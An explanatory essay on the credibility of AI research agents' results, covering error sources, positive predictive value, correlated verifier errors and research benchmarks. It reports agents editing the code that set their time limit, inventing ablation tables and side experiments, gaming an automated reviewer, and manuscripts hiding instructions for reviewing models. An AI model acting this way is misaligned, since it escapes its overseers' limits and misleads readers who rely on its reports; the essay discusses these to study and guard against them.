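# When the results of AI research agents can be trusted

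## What AI research agents are and what it means to trust their results

An AI research agent is a computer system, built around a large language model, that carries out some part of scientific research and chooses its own next steps. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) does not count a system as an agent if a person picks every step and the model only executes it. Some agents handle a single stage, such as analysing a dataset, while others produce a finished paper from a one-line topic. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) points out that literature reviewers, full-paper pipelines and peer-review systems all carry the same label, although they do different jobs and are held to different standards of evidence.

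An agent can finish a research task and still report it wrongly. Its capability (what it can do) is therefore separate from its credibility (whether outsiders have good reason to believe what it reports).

### How an agent works, and where errors enter

A language model by itself only produces text. To do research it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, files, memory and a working loop. The model writes code, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next piece of code. In a laboratory, the harness sends commands to instruments and returns their readings. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical loop, from a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers. If a program crashes, the harness returns the error message and the model gets up to four more attempts. After each experiment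 the model writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal and plans the next experiment, for up to five rounds. It then writes a paper from the notes and figures, section by section.

A hypothetical study shows what can go wrong. Suppose a city's bicycle-hire scheme has a program that forecasts the next day's hires from the temperature and the day of the week, and its forecasts are off by 400 hires on average. The operator gives an agent this program and three years of records, and asks it for a publishable improvement.

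The agent begins with a question, here whether to add wind speed. It searches a database of papers, finds nothing and labels the idea new. But transport researchers may have studied it for decades under another name. In the AI Scientist, each model checked the novelty of its own ideas, and on one topic GPT-4o judged all 51 of its ideas novel. When Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the system independently for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, it classed micro-batching, a well-established training technique, as novel.

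The next problem is the experiment's design. The agent tunes the new forecasting program carefully and leaves the old one as it was, so any gain may come from the tuning and have nothing to do with wind. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their system had trouble keeping size and running time equal across the programs it compared. They suspect that the strong results in one of its better papers, on a language model with an added "style adapter", came simply from the adapter making the model bigger.

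The code introduces a different kind of error. The agent joins the weather file to the hire file with the dates off by one day, so the forecast for Tuesday uses the wind measured on Tuesday, which isn't available when the forecast is made on Monday night. The program runs without an error message and the scores improve. Several AI Scientist experiments went wrong in the same way, when code for predicting the next piece of a text leaked information from later in the text.

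Then the agent has to choose which run to report. Training starts from random numbers, so repeated runs of one program differ a little. Suppose their errors have a standard deviation of 10 bicycles, and the agent tries twenty variants and reports the best. Even if none of them is really better than the old program, the winner will look better by about 19 bicycles, because the lowest of twenty draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), a successor system, makes selection part of its method by growing a tree of program versions and continuing from the best-performing ones. This is a sensible way to search, but it overstates how good the winner is unless the final score comes from held-out data, which the agent cannot see while it works.

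Suppose the error does fall, from 400 to 380. The agent interprets this to mean that wind keeps cyclists at home, but the real cause may be rain that tends to fall on windy days. Agents also make cruder mistakes, as in one AI Scientist paper where the system reported a "3.3% improvement (from 0.090 to 0.093)" on a measure where lower is better.

The write-up is the last stage where errors can enter. The agent may take the figure 380 from a run of a different experiment, an error called misattribution. Or it may add a sentence about a second city that it never tested. Lu and colleagues found a paper that named the wrong computer hardware, because the system had no way to know which hardware was used. An early version of their instructions required ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what that part contributes), and when the system had not run any, it sometimes invented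 the whole table. They report that an explicit instruction to include only observed results solved this, but it does not seem to be a general cure. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a later system that had a similar instruction but still produced several papers reporting side experiments that never took place. The main results contained no such inventions, which makes the remaining ones harder for a reviewer to spot.

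Most of these examples come from models that are now about two years old, and their successors may make these errors less often. Human researchers also make all of these errors.

### What a reader may want from a result

A reader who asks whether a result can be trusted may be asking one or more of four questions. The first is whether the result is true, for example whether wind speed really improves the forecast. The second is whether it is reproducible, meaning that someone else with the same code and data would get the same number. The third is whether the report matches the work, meaning that the agent ran the experiments the report describes and they produced the numbers it gives. The fourth is whether the result is new.

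Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. Every rerun reproduces the one-day slip in the weather file exactly, so a reproducible result can still be wrong. The claim about the second city might be true even though that city was never tested.

Lu and colleagues examined one AI Scientist paper that reported its main results accurately but, they suspected, explained them wrongly. The paper proposed a new design for a diffusion model, a kind of program that learns to generate data by removing noise. The design had two branches, one for overall structure and one for local detail. The main numbers matched the experimental logs exactly, and the researchers had kept the files needed to rerun the work. As far as they knew, few people had studied the idea. But a mistake in the code gave the "local" branch essentially the same view of the data as the other branch. The scores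 still mostly improved, and the researchers thought this was probably because the two branches acted as specialists and divided the work between them, which is a known technique. They noted that seeing this took some knowledge of the field, and that the system's automated reviewer only partly caught it.

Provenance is the record of which run, file and version of the code produced a number. It lets an outsider check whether the report matches the work and whether the number can be reproduced, but it cannot show that the code measured the right thing.

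Outsiders can't directly see whether a result is true, so they can reasonably ask only for a credible result, one that has passed checks that would probably have caught an error. If sound and unsound studies pass a check equally often, passing it gives no reason to believe a study.

### Domain knowledge, outside checks and human oversight

Developers have tried three main ways to make agents' results more credible. One is to give the agent a domain prior, which is knowledge of the field that it has before it sees the data. The prior can be text, tools, written procedures, curated records or hard constraints. ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, pairs a language model with software tools that chemists already use. A skill, which is a reusable file of written instructions for one kind of task, takes less work to provide. In the bicycle study, a skill containing the rule "use only weather data available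 the evening before" might have prevented the leak.

Another way is external verification, which means checking a result by a method that does not depend on the judgment of the agent that produced it. Whatever does the checking is the verifier. In FunSearch, a system that has produced new mathematical results, a language model proposes programs and a separate evaluator runs and scores each one. This separation matters because a model can misjudge its own work. Ding and colleagues cite a finding by ChemCrow's developers that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own output. The agent must also be unable to change the verifier. When experiments in the AI Scientist overran their time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code that set the limit. For the bicycle forecast, a good verifier would be next month's hires, which have not happened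 yet. Verifiers range from proof-checking programs, which are the strongest, to the opinion of another language model, which is among the weakest. A language model used as a verifier is called an LLM judge. It often works from a rubric, a list of separate conditions to mark as met or not met.

The third way is human oversight. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, chose three manuscripts by a later version of the AI Scientist to submit to a scientific workshop. They picked out the most promising outputs at each stage and, before choosing the manuscripts, checked that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. They did not alter the papers. The aim of oversight is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the agent's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A harness that requests many approvals does not achieve this if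 the supervisor approves everything.

These measures catch different errors. Testing the forecast on next month's hires would reveal the lucky run and the leaked wind data, since the forecast would do worse than the paper reported. A person or a program would have to compare the paper with the files to discover that the second city was imaginary.

### From robot scientists to automated papers

The idea of automating research is much older than language models. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) traces it to DENDRAL, a 1960s program that used knowledge of chemistry to work out molecular structures from instrument data. Most such programs only analysed data that people gave them. Adam, a robotic laboratory that Ross King's group started up at the end of 2005, also ran its own experiments.

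Adam studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast had certain enzymes but not which genes encoded them. Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism to identify these "orphan" enzymes. It looked up the genes for the same enzymes in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis in a formal language, such as encodesORFtoEC('YBR166C', '1.1.1.25'), which links a yeast gene to a class of enzyme. Adam then deduced from the model which nutrients should affect the growth of a strain lacking that gene. Its robots grew that strain and normal yeast with and without those nutrients, and a statistical analysis confirmed or refuted the hypothesis.

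Adam confirmed 12 of the 20 hypotheses it tested about 13 enzymes. The researchers verified three of its conclusions by hand, and a literature search found existing evidence for another six, which made them more credible but less new.

One conclusion was wrong. Adam's growth experiments supported the hypothesis that a particular gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase. The gene turned out to encode part of a protein that regulates metabolism, and this could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast had no representation of that kind of regulation, so Adam never considered it. The case is awkward for anyone who thinks a physical experiment settles the matter. The measurements were external to Adam's reasoning and there is no sign that they were faulty. They tested a prediction, and a rival explanation missing from the domain prior made the same prediction. (Sparkes and colleagues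 add that the gene may in fact do both jobs.)

Adam's record of its work set it apart from most human laboratories. *The Automation of Science* (2009), the main report on Adam, describes over 10,000 linked units of research, nested ten levels deep, that tie 6.6 million measurements to a logical description of why and how Adam made them. A reader can go from the overall investigation down through one enzyme, one gene and one nutrient to a single replicate. In *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*, King, Liakata and colleagues (2011) explain that this took no extra discipline, because a machine produces the record as a by-product of planning every step explicitly. They also reused the data for a different question and found that yeast generally grew better after losing a non-essential enzyme.

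Automated machine learning was the other forerunner. It searches a fixed set of options for a learning program that performs well. In *Auto-WEKA*, Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012) let a program choose among 27 basic classification methods, a dozen ways of combining or modifying them, and all their settings, and tested it on 21 datasets. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), one neural network proposes designs for others. The system trains each design, measures its accuracy on held-out data and uses that accuracy as a reward to steer the next proposals. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a review of the field, reports that the early work used 800 graphics processors for two weeks. But the resulting claim was only that a certain design reaches a certain accuracy on certain data. Because accuracy both guided the search and tested the claim, a final score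 on fresh data was enough to guard against choosing a design that had done well by chance.

The AI Scientist of 2024 dropped that restriction and produced papers for less than $15 each. Its goal was a good paper, which no program can measure the way it measures accuracy, so its developers used an LLM judge, a version of GPT-4o that read the text of each manuscript and scored it by the guidelines of a leading conference. On 500 real conference submissions, this automated reviewer agreed with the actual decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with each other, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) of 0.65 against 0.66 for humans. But human reviewers agree with each other rather poorly. The automated reviewer also worked only from the manuscript's text, without the figures, so it could not have detected a one-day slip in a weather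 file. Lu and colleagues advised treating the papers as hints to follow up rather than taking them at face value.

The independent test had similar results. Beel and colleagues had the system attempt twelve experiments. Five failed because of coding errors, and several of the manuscripts contained invented numbers. One experiment meant to save energy reported better accuracy while using more computing resources. The researchers also thought that a reviewer who only skimmed such papers might struggle to tell them from human work.

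*The AI Scientist-v2* no longer needed a starting program written by people for each topic. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Human reviewers gave one paper an average score of 6.33, high enough that it would probably have been accepted, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference. In the 2026 report Lu and colleagues also retested an updated automated reviewer on conference papers from 2025, too recent to be in its training data. Its balanced accuracy was 0.66, again close to the human figure. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, about as many as a coin toss would, and this kind of error matters most for deciding what to believe. The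 corresponding human rate, from an earlier experiment on other papers, was 17%.

Beneventano and colleagues distinguish critiquing a paper's text from verifying the work behind it, which explains why better reviewing models would not be enough. Critique can find a claim that looks unsupported or contradicts another section, and the paper may improve as a result. But checking whether the experiment ran correctly requires examining the code and data. At every cycle, a measurement or score tested Adam's hypotheses and the designs in automated machine learning, and determined what happened next. An agent that writes papers still has such tests at some stages, since code either runs or crashes and held-out data give a number, but there is no comparable test for choosing a worthwhile question or judging what the number means.

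Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that nine used their results to choose the next step. By their count, a measurement or checker outside the system guided that choice in only one of the nine, a materials-science platform called CAMEO that predates language-model agents. The researchers' labels are rough, since a second coder who checked ten systems agreed on the level of autonomy only half the time.

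## What probability theory says about believing an agent's result

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. Its experiments detect a true effect 80% of the time (their statistical power). When there is no effect, chance still produces a positive result 5% of the time. Even if the agent makes no mistakes, it will report about 40 true findings and 47 or 48 false ones, so a finding picked at random has only a 46% chance of being true.

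Write π for the share of tested hypotheses that are true, p for the power and α for the false-positive rate. True positives make up a share πp of all tests, and false positives a share (1 − π)α. The chance that a positive finding is true, known as its positive predictive value or PPV, is therefore

PPV = πp / (πp + (1 − π)α)

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this calculation famous, using the odds R = π/(1 − π) in place of π. In one of its examples, researchers test 100,000 gene variants for links to schizophrenia, perhaps ten of which are truly associated with it. With 60% power, a finding that just reaches significance at the 5% level has about a 0.12% chance of being true.

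Testing better hypotheses raises the PPV. If 20% of the agent's hypotheses are true instead of 5%, the PPV rises from 46% to 80% with no change to the experiments. An agent that tests every hypothesis it can generate lowers π, and therefore the PPV.

The calculations so far include only chance errors. Ioannidis adds a term u for bias, the share of analyses that should have come out negative but are reported as positive because of faults in design, analysis or reporting. For an agent, u would cover leaked data, misattributed numbers and invented tables. If u is 10%, the PPV in the first example falls from 46% to 23%. Larger experiments cannot remove this bias. In a reply to critics, Ioannidis (2007) notes that even without chance errors, the PPV is at most 1 − u/(R + u), which is 34% in this example.

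### What a check adds

A verifier that passes 90% of true findings and rejects 90% of false ones would pass 36 of the 40 true findings and about 5 of the false ones. This would raise the PPV from 46% to 88%. The calculation is simpler in odds, because a pass multiplies the odds that a finding is true by 9, which is the rate at which true findings pass (0.9) divided by the rate at which false ones do (0.1).

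The same arithmetic applies to a human supervisor. One who approves everything has a ratio of 1, so their approval doesn't change the odds that a result is correct. The AI Scientist project's updated automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that a conference had rejected and, judging by its balanced accuracy, about 84% of those the conference had accepted. If the conference's decisions were treated as correct, the reviewer's approval would multiply the odds that a paper deserved acceptance by only 1.6.

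Domain knowledge, outside checks and human oversight therefore affect different terms in the formula. A good domain prior raises π. It can also lower u; in the bicycle study, a rule against using the next day's weather would do this. But a prior can also rule out a true hypothesis, as Adam's model of yeast did with the glutaminase gene, and more testing won't reveal a hypothesis that the agent never considers. Verifiers and overseers affect the formula through their two pass rates, which someone has to measure.

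### Errors that the checker shares

The 88% figure assumes that the verifier is equally likely to catch every false finding. But a verifier built on the same model as the agent may miss the same mistakes the agent does. If half of the false findings come from such mistakes, all 24 or so of these pass, along with two or three of the others, and the PPV is only about 58%. A test of the verifier that left out these mistakes would still measure a 90% detection rate.

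Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give the general formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates a and b, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at the rate

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

If two models misjudge 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 0.5% of false claims. At worst, the more accurate model would err only where the other does, so both would be wrong on 5%, which is no better than using the more accurate model alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.26, both would be wrong on 2.2%, more than four times the rate for independent errors.

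That correlation is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, partly by training simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier the share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

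Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation φ, the judges are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. With φ at 0.39, the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited panel would be worth no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors are debatable, since the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people on items that people often dispute, but Kohli found a similar shortfall in independent votes on a different kind of task.

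Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. When a second model's review helps, it is also hard to tell whether that is because the model is different or because it is a better reviewer. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted errors in code and documents that a model had written. One review by that model plus one by another model found more errors than two reviews by the model that wrote the material. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models.

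New data give a more independent check. If a second study with the same power and false-positive rate is also positive, the PPV in the first example rises from 46% to 93%. An agent does not get this increase by rerunning its own code on the same data. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) makes this case for replication and cites a survey in which only six of 166 repeatedly studied links between genes and diseases replicated consistently.

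### What many attempts do

Agents can easily repeat an analysis many times, which can raise the effective α. One test of a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of a positive result, but twenty independent tests have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one. If the agent tries twenty independent analyses of each hypothesis and reports any positive result, the PPV in the first example falls from 46% to under 8%. Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so the effective α usually rises less than this.

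Choosing the best score has a similar effect, as in the bicycle study, where the agent reported the best of twenty variants. When all runs are equally good, the best score exceeds the average by chance, by about 1.5 standard deviations for ten runs, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Mo (2026) points out in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that a reader of the finished paper often can't tell that the result was selected this way.

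Agents can draw conflicting conclusions from the same dataset, depending on what they are asked to find. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey and told both to make only defensible choices. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no correlation. The first found that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 additional units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no difference (p = 0.86).

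The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the second agent reported its estimate per unit. Per 10 units, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to +0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate. The analysis the second agent found was too imprecise to detect an effect that small. But a reader who saw only the second agent's conclusion would still have been misled.

### Plans, corrections and fresh data

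The oldest remedy is to have the agent commit to one analysis before it sees the data, which brings α back to 5%. The commitment has to be stored where the agent can't edit it.

Another way to limit false positives is to correct for the number of tests. The simplest rule divides the threshold by that number, so each of twenty tests must reach 0.25% instead of 5%, and the chance of any false positive is again about 5%. The stricter threshold reduces power, from 80% to about 41% in this example. The count must include every test the agent ran, even those it abandoned.

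Held-out data remove the need to count the agent's attempts, provided that the agent uses the data only once. Guo (2026) simulated the danger of reuse in *Evidence-Gated Research*. The simulation generated variants of a program, none of which was an improvement, and used a statistical test to decide whether to adopt one. When the choice of variant did not depend on the test data, the variant wrongly passed 0.052% of the time. When the same data were used both to pick the best of 64 variants and to test it, the rate was 3.8%, about 73 times as high. When the best variant was instead tested on fresh data, the rate fell to 0.063%. All three rates are low because the test was very cautious.

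### E-values and POPPER

These remedies suit a study with a fixed end, but an agent tends to look at the results, decide whether it needs more evidence and look again. If it stops the first time an ordinary p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect) falls below 5%, it will produce false positives far more than 5% of the time.

An e-value remains valid when an experimenter checks the results repeatedly. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains it as the winnings of someone who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis (the claim that there is no effect). If the null is true, the bets are fair and the bettor finishes with $1 on average. The chance of finishing with $20 or more is then at most 1 in 20, since otherwise the average would exceed $1. Rejecting the null when the e-value reaches 1/α therefore keeps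 the false-positive rate at or below α. The bettor can stop at any time or stake all the winnings on the next experiment, which multiplies the e-values together.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built POPPER, an agent system based on this idea, and described it in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must face tests that could refute it. One hypothesis it tested was that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The null hypothesis is that ZAP70 does not regulate it.

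A design agent proposes something that should hold if the null hypothesis is true, for example that ZAP70 activity does not correlate with the activity of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. The agent sees only the names and descriptions of the data columns, so it can't pick a test by looking for promising numbers. Another language model checks that the test is relevant. An execution agent then writes and runs the code and returns a p-value P, which the system converts into an e-value. The published figures fit the rule e = 1/(2√P).

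For ZAP70, the first experiment had a p-value of 1, which gave an e-value of 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which brought the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, but the final product implies that the system assigned it an e-value of 0.5. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.78, above the threshold of 10 for a 10% false-positive rate, so POPPER declared the hypothesis validated.

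Across three collections of hypotheses, POPPER's false-positive rate was between 8% and 10%, against a target of 10%. It validated about 60% of the true hypotheses. Combining the p-values by an older method that does not account for optional stopping gave false-positive rates of 17% to 31%. On one collection, nine biologists and bioinformaticians took almost ten times as long as POPPER and did about as well, although the group was too small to detect a modest difference in performance.

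The mathematical guarantee holds only if each test follows from the null hypothesis and each p-value is valid, and both conditions depend on language models' judgments. Without the relevance check, the false-positive rate reached 34% in one collection. With the check in place but a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reached 78%. The experiment was also fairly easy, because Huang and colleagues made false hypotheses by shuffling columns of data, which removes every real relationship. A false hypothesis is harder to detect when the correlation is real but has another cause. Fa and Culjak raise the related objection that POPPER only reanalyses existing data, which may not distinguish between the rival explanations.

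E-values also don't correct for searching in many places, only for looking repeatedly over time, as *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) points out. In another of Guo's simulations, a program tested a long series of worthless candidates, each with its own valid e-value. After 500 candidates, it had a 99.9% chance of having adopted at least one. Guo's remedy is to raise the threshold for adopting a candidate as the series goes on.

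### Which verifiers are strongest

Ding and colleagues rank verifiers by whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true and by how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right. The table follows their order, strongest first.

| Verifier | What a pass leaves unchecked |
|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what the author intended |
| Executable test, such as a score on held-out data | Cases outside the test, and whether the right number came from the right mechanism |
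| Physical measurement or simulator | Whatever the instruments do not record, and the explanation of the result |
| Comparison with cited sources | Whether the sources are right and the conclusion follows from them |
| Model trained to give scores | Whether the scores still mean anything for unfamiliar kinds of output |
| Human expert | Anything the expert did not see, such as the code behind a figure |
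| Agreement among agents | Errors that the agents share |
| A language model's own opinion | Potentially any error in the claim |

The table ranks verifiers by independence and resistance to manipulation, not by measured accuracy. A careful expert may well catch more errors than a program with two trivial tests, although the program ranks higher. A verifier affects the PPV only through its pass rates, which its rank does not determine.

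Different verifiers can also check different claims in the same study. When an agent proves a theorem, the proof checker settles whether the proof is valid, but often only a model has judged whether the formal statement matches the original question. An equation that predicts held-out measurements well may be one of many that would. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked claim tends to make the interpretation beside it seem more credible.

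### Searching against an imperfect verifier

A verifier with a good ratio can still accept mostly wrong answers when an agent makes many attempts and few are right. Take again the verifier that passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and let an agent submit attempts until one passes. On a problem where half of its attempts are right, 10% of the accepted answers are wrong. On a problem where 1% are right, 92% of the accepted answers are wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that a few extra attempts help almost as much as they would with a perfect verifier, but that the success rate then levels off. On the harder problem, it never exceeds 8%, however many attempts the agent makes.

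The number of attempts is therefore evidence about whether a passing result is correct. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds that a pass was more likely to be false the more attempts the model needed to get it. If a false pass does enough harm, the best number of attempts can be zero, according to *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024).

These calculations assume that the agent guesses blindly. An agent that learns from the verifier's verdicts will do more damage, because it moves towards whatever wrong answers the verifier accepts. Ding and colleagues describe this risk in systems that keep the drafts their own automated reviewer scores highly. If the reviewer gives higher scores to confident phrasing, the system learns to write confidently. A manuscript can also contain hidden instructions that the reviewing model follows.

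Repeated voting helps only under demanding conditions. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the number of votes needed in a run with a limited number of selection decisions. If there are 100 decisions and the acceptable risk of any false selection is 5%, taking 137 votes at each decision and following the majority is enough, provided that the votes are independent and no bad candidate has more than a one-in-three chance of winning a single vote. A verifier with good average accuracy can still fail the last condition, because there may be some bad candidates that it approves nearly every time. A search that learns from the verdicts will tend to find those candidates.

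### Who checks the checker

If an agent's result needs a verifier, the verifier seems to need one too. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) faced this problem after generating 1,000 economics papers, too many for them to review by hand. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes it as a version of a known puzzle in economics about who monitors a hired monitor.

The regress can stop in several places. Some proof checkers have a core small enough for people to inspect, and people can check a forecast against next month's data. Where neither is possible, they can test a verifier on known errors, as Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott did. This doesn't require another verifier, because whoever planted an error knows where it is. But the planted errors must resemble natural ones, including the kind that both the verifier and the agent tend to miss.

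Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors that needs no known answers. They ask two models, separately, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, the test can't distinguish them from two models that are right. The method therefore gives a minimum for shared error, which can be close to zero for models that are consistently wrong.

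### Where the simple model fails

Nobody knows the prior probability π in advance. Wren (2005) made this objection to Ioannidis in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, arguing that the prior is what is in question. The formula can still show how high π must be for a positive finding to be more likely true than false. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, π must be above about 6%, and a bias of 10% raises that threshold to 15%.

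Researchers can sometimes estimate an agent's share of good proposals afterwards. In *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for up to 50 changes each that would speed up a software package. They timed every change repeatedly and used e-values to bound the share that really worked. They estimated that at least 15% of Opus's changes and at most 11% of Haiku's produced a speedup of at least 5%. They ran each model only once, on one package, but the method could be used to measure π for a particular agent and task.

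The model also discards information. Goodman and Greenland (2007) object that it severely understates the evidence that studies can provide. Ioannidis replied that the formula accepts any threshold. A study with 80% power at a threshold of 0.1% gives a PPV of 98%, even when π is only 5%. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines another simplification, the division of hypotheses into true and false. For example, adding wind speed probably changes a forecast by some amount, so it is more useful to ask whether the change is large enough to matter.

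An agent's tests are rarely independent. Twenty analyses that share a faulty data file can all reach the same wrong result, and their agreement then looks like confirmation.

Exploratory work fits the model worst, because there is no list of hypotheses to count. Mo recalls the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it. On this view, an agent may search freely, and the PPV applies only to a later test on data not used in the search. Fa and Culjak would treat everything an agent extracts from existing data as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it. That seems too strict for a forecast, which new data can test directly. It is more reasonable for a causal claim, because a hidden third factor can produce the same correlation in new data.

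## Benchmarks that compare agents with known human results

Measuring how often an agent's results are right requires knowing the right answers. Evaluators usually give the agent a problem that people have already solved and hide the solution. Suppose the bicycle operator's staff had cut the forecasting error from 400 hires to 360. The operator could give an agent the old program and measure how much it reduces the error on new data. An agent that reached 390 would have achieved a quarter of the staff's improvement, and the operator could calculate this without judging whether the agent's paper was convincing.

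Several benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method) compare agents with known human results. They differ mainly in how much of the finished human work the agent can see.

### Repeating a published study

In CORE-Bench, which Princeton researchers released in 2024, the agent gets the code and data behind a published paper. It has to make the code run and answer questions about the output, such as what accuracy a program reached. The developers ran the code several times, so they know the right answers and how much the results vary between runs. The 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, where the agent must work out how to install and run everything, the best agent at launch completed 21% of the tasks.

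CORE-Bench's developers declared it solved in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in their own harness and 78% in Claude Code, a harness made by Anthropic. Its score rose to 95% after people corrected grading errors. Changing the harness and correcting the grading therefore added 53 points, more than half of the final score. Ding and colleagues cite an audit that found that evaluations of agents often omit details of the harness. Errors in answer keys are also common. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives the example of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures in which about 6% of the test labels are wrong or ambiguous.

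PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is harder because the agent gets only the text of a paper and must write the code itself. It covers 20 machine-learning papers. Because there is no single right answer, the developers worked with the papers' authors to write rubrics with 8,316 conditions in total, covering whether the code implements the method, whether it runs and whether the results match the paper's. An LLM judge marks each condition, so the score's reliability depends on the judge's. The best agent at launch, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On a subset of three papers, people with doctoral-level training in machine learning reached 41% after 48 hours.

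Both benchmarks score agents against the published result, so an agent that reproduced an error in the original study would get full marks.

### Matching human scores

When a task has a numerical score, the agent can use any method. MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction program for a dataset. A script works out where the agent's predictions would have placed on the human leaderboard. The best agent at launch, using OpenAI's o1-preview model, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. With eight attempts at each competition, it earned a medal at least once in 34.1% of them. The higher figure is relevant only to a user who can tell which attempt succeeded.

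RE-Bench, which the evaluation organisation METR released in 2024, tested people and agents under the same conditions. Each of its seven tasks comes with a weak but working solution, a machine with one to six H100 graphics processors and a way to score progress. One task is to make code for these processors run faster. The best agents at launch scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the agents.

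Agents have improved a great deal since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that current public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a language model, such as deception, and measured their progress on public benchmarks. The best of these methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvement also carried over to a benchmark the agents had not worked on.

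### Running scientists' own workflows

Researchers at Stanford University and the team behind Terminal-Bench launched Terminal-Bench-Science in August 2026. Its tasks come from work that scientists have done. One task is to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using satellite images and experts' written instructions. Another is to write a computer-checkable proof of a known theorem. Programs test the finished work in a separate environment from the agent's. Before accepting a task, reviewers run agents that try to cheat on it.

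Only 70 of 920 proposals became tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science. Reviewers looked for work that current agents could not easily do, and calibrated the set against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. At launch, Opus 5 had the highest score, 30.0%, followed by Sol with 22.4%. Snorkel AI, one of the project's sponsors, later listed two models released in September 2026 on its leaderboard for the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3%.

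Some of this rise may come from how reviewers chose the tasks. If they favour tasks that two particular models fail, a new model with the same overall ability but different weaknesses will score higher than either. For the same reason, the 30% figure does not estimate how much scientific work Opus 5 could do.

### InnovationEval

In all of these tasks, the agent either follows a given method or improves a score by any means. InnovationEval, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests whether an agent can invent a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. The agents had to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage at which developers improve a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. The human result for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches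 itself from its earlier mistakes.

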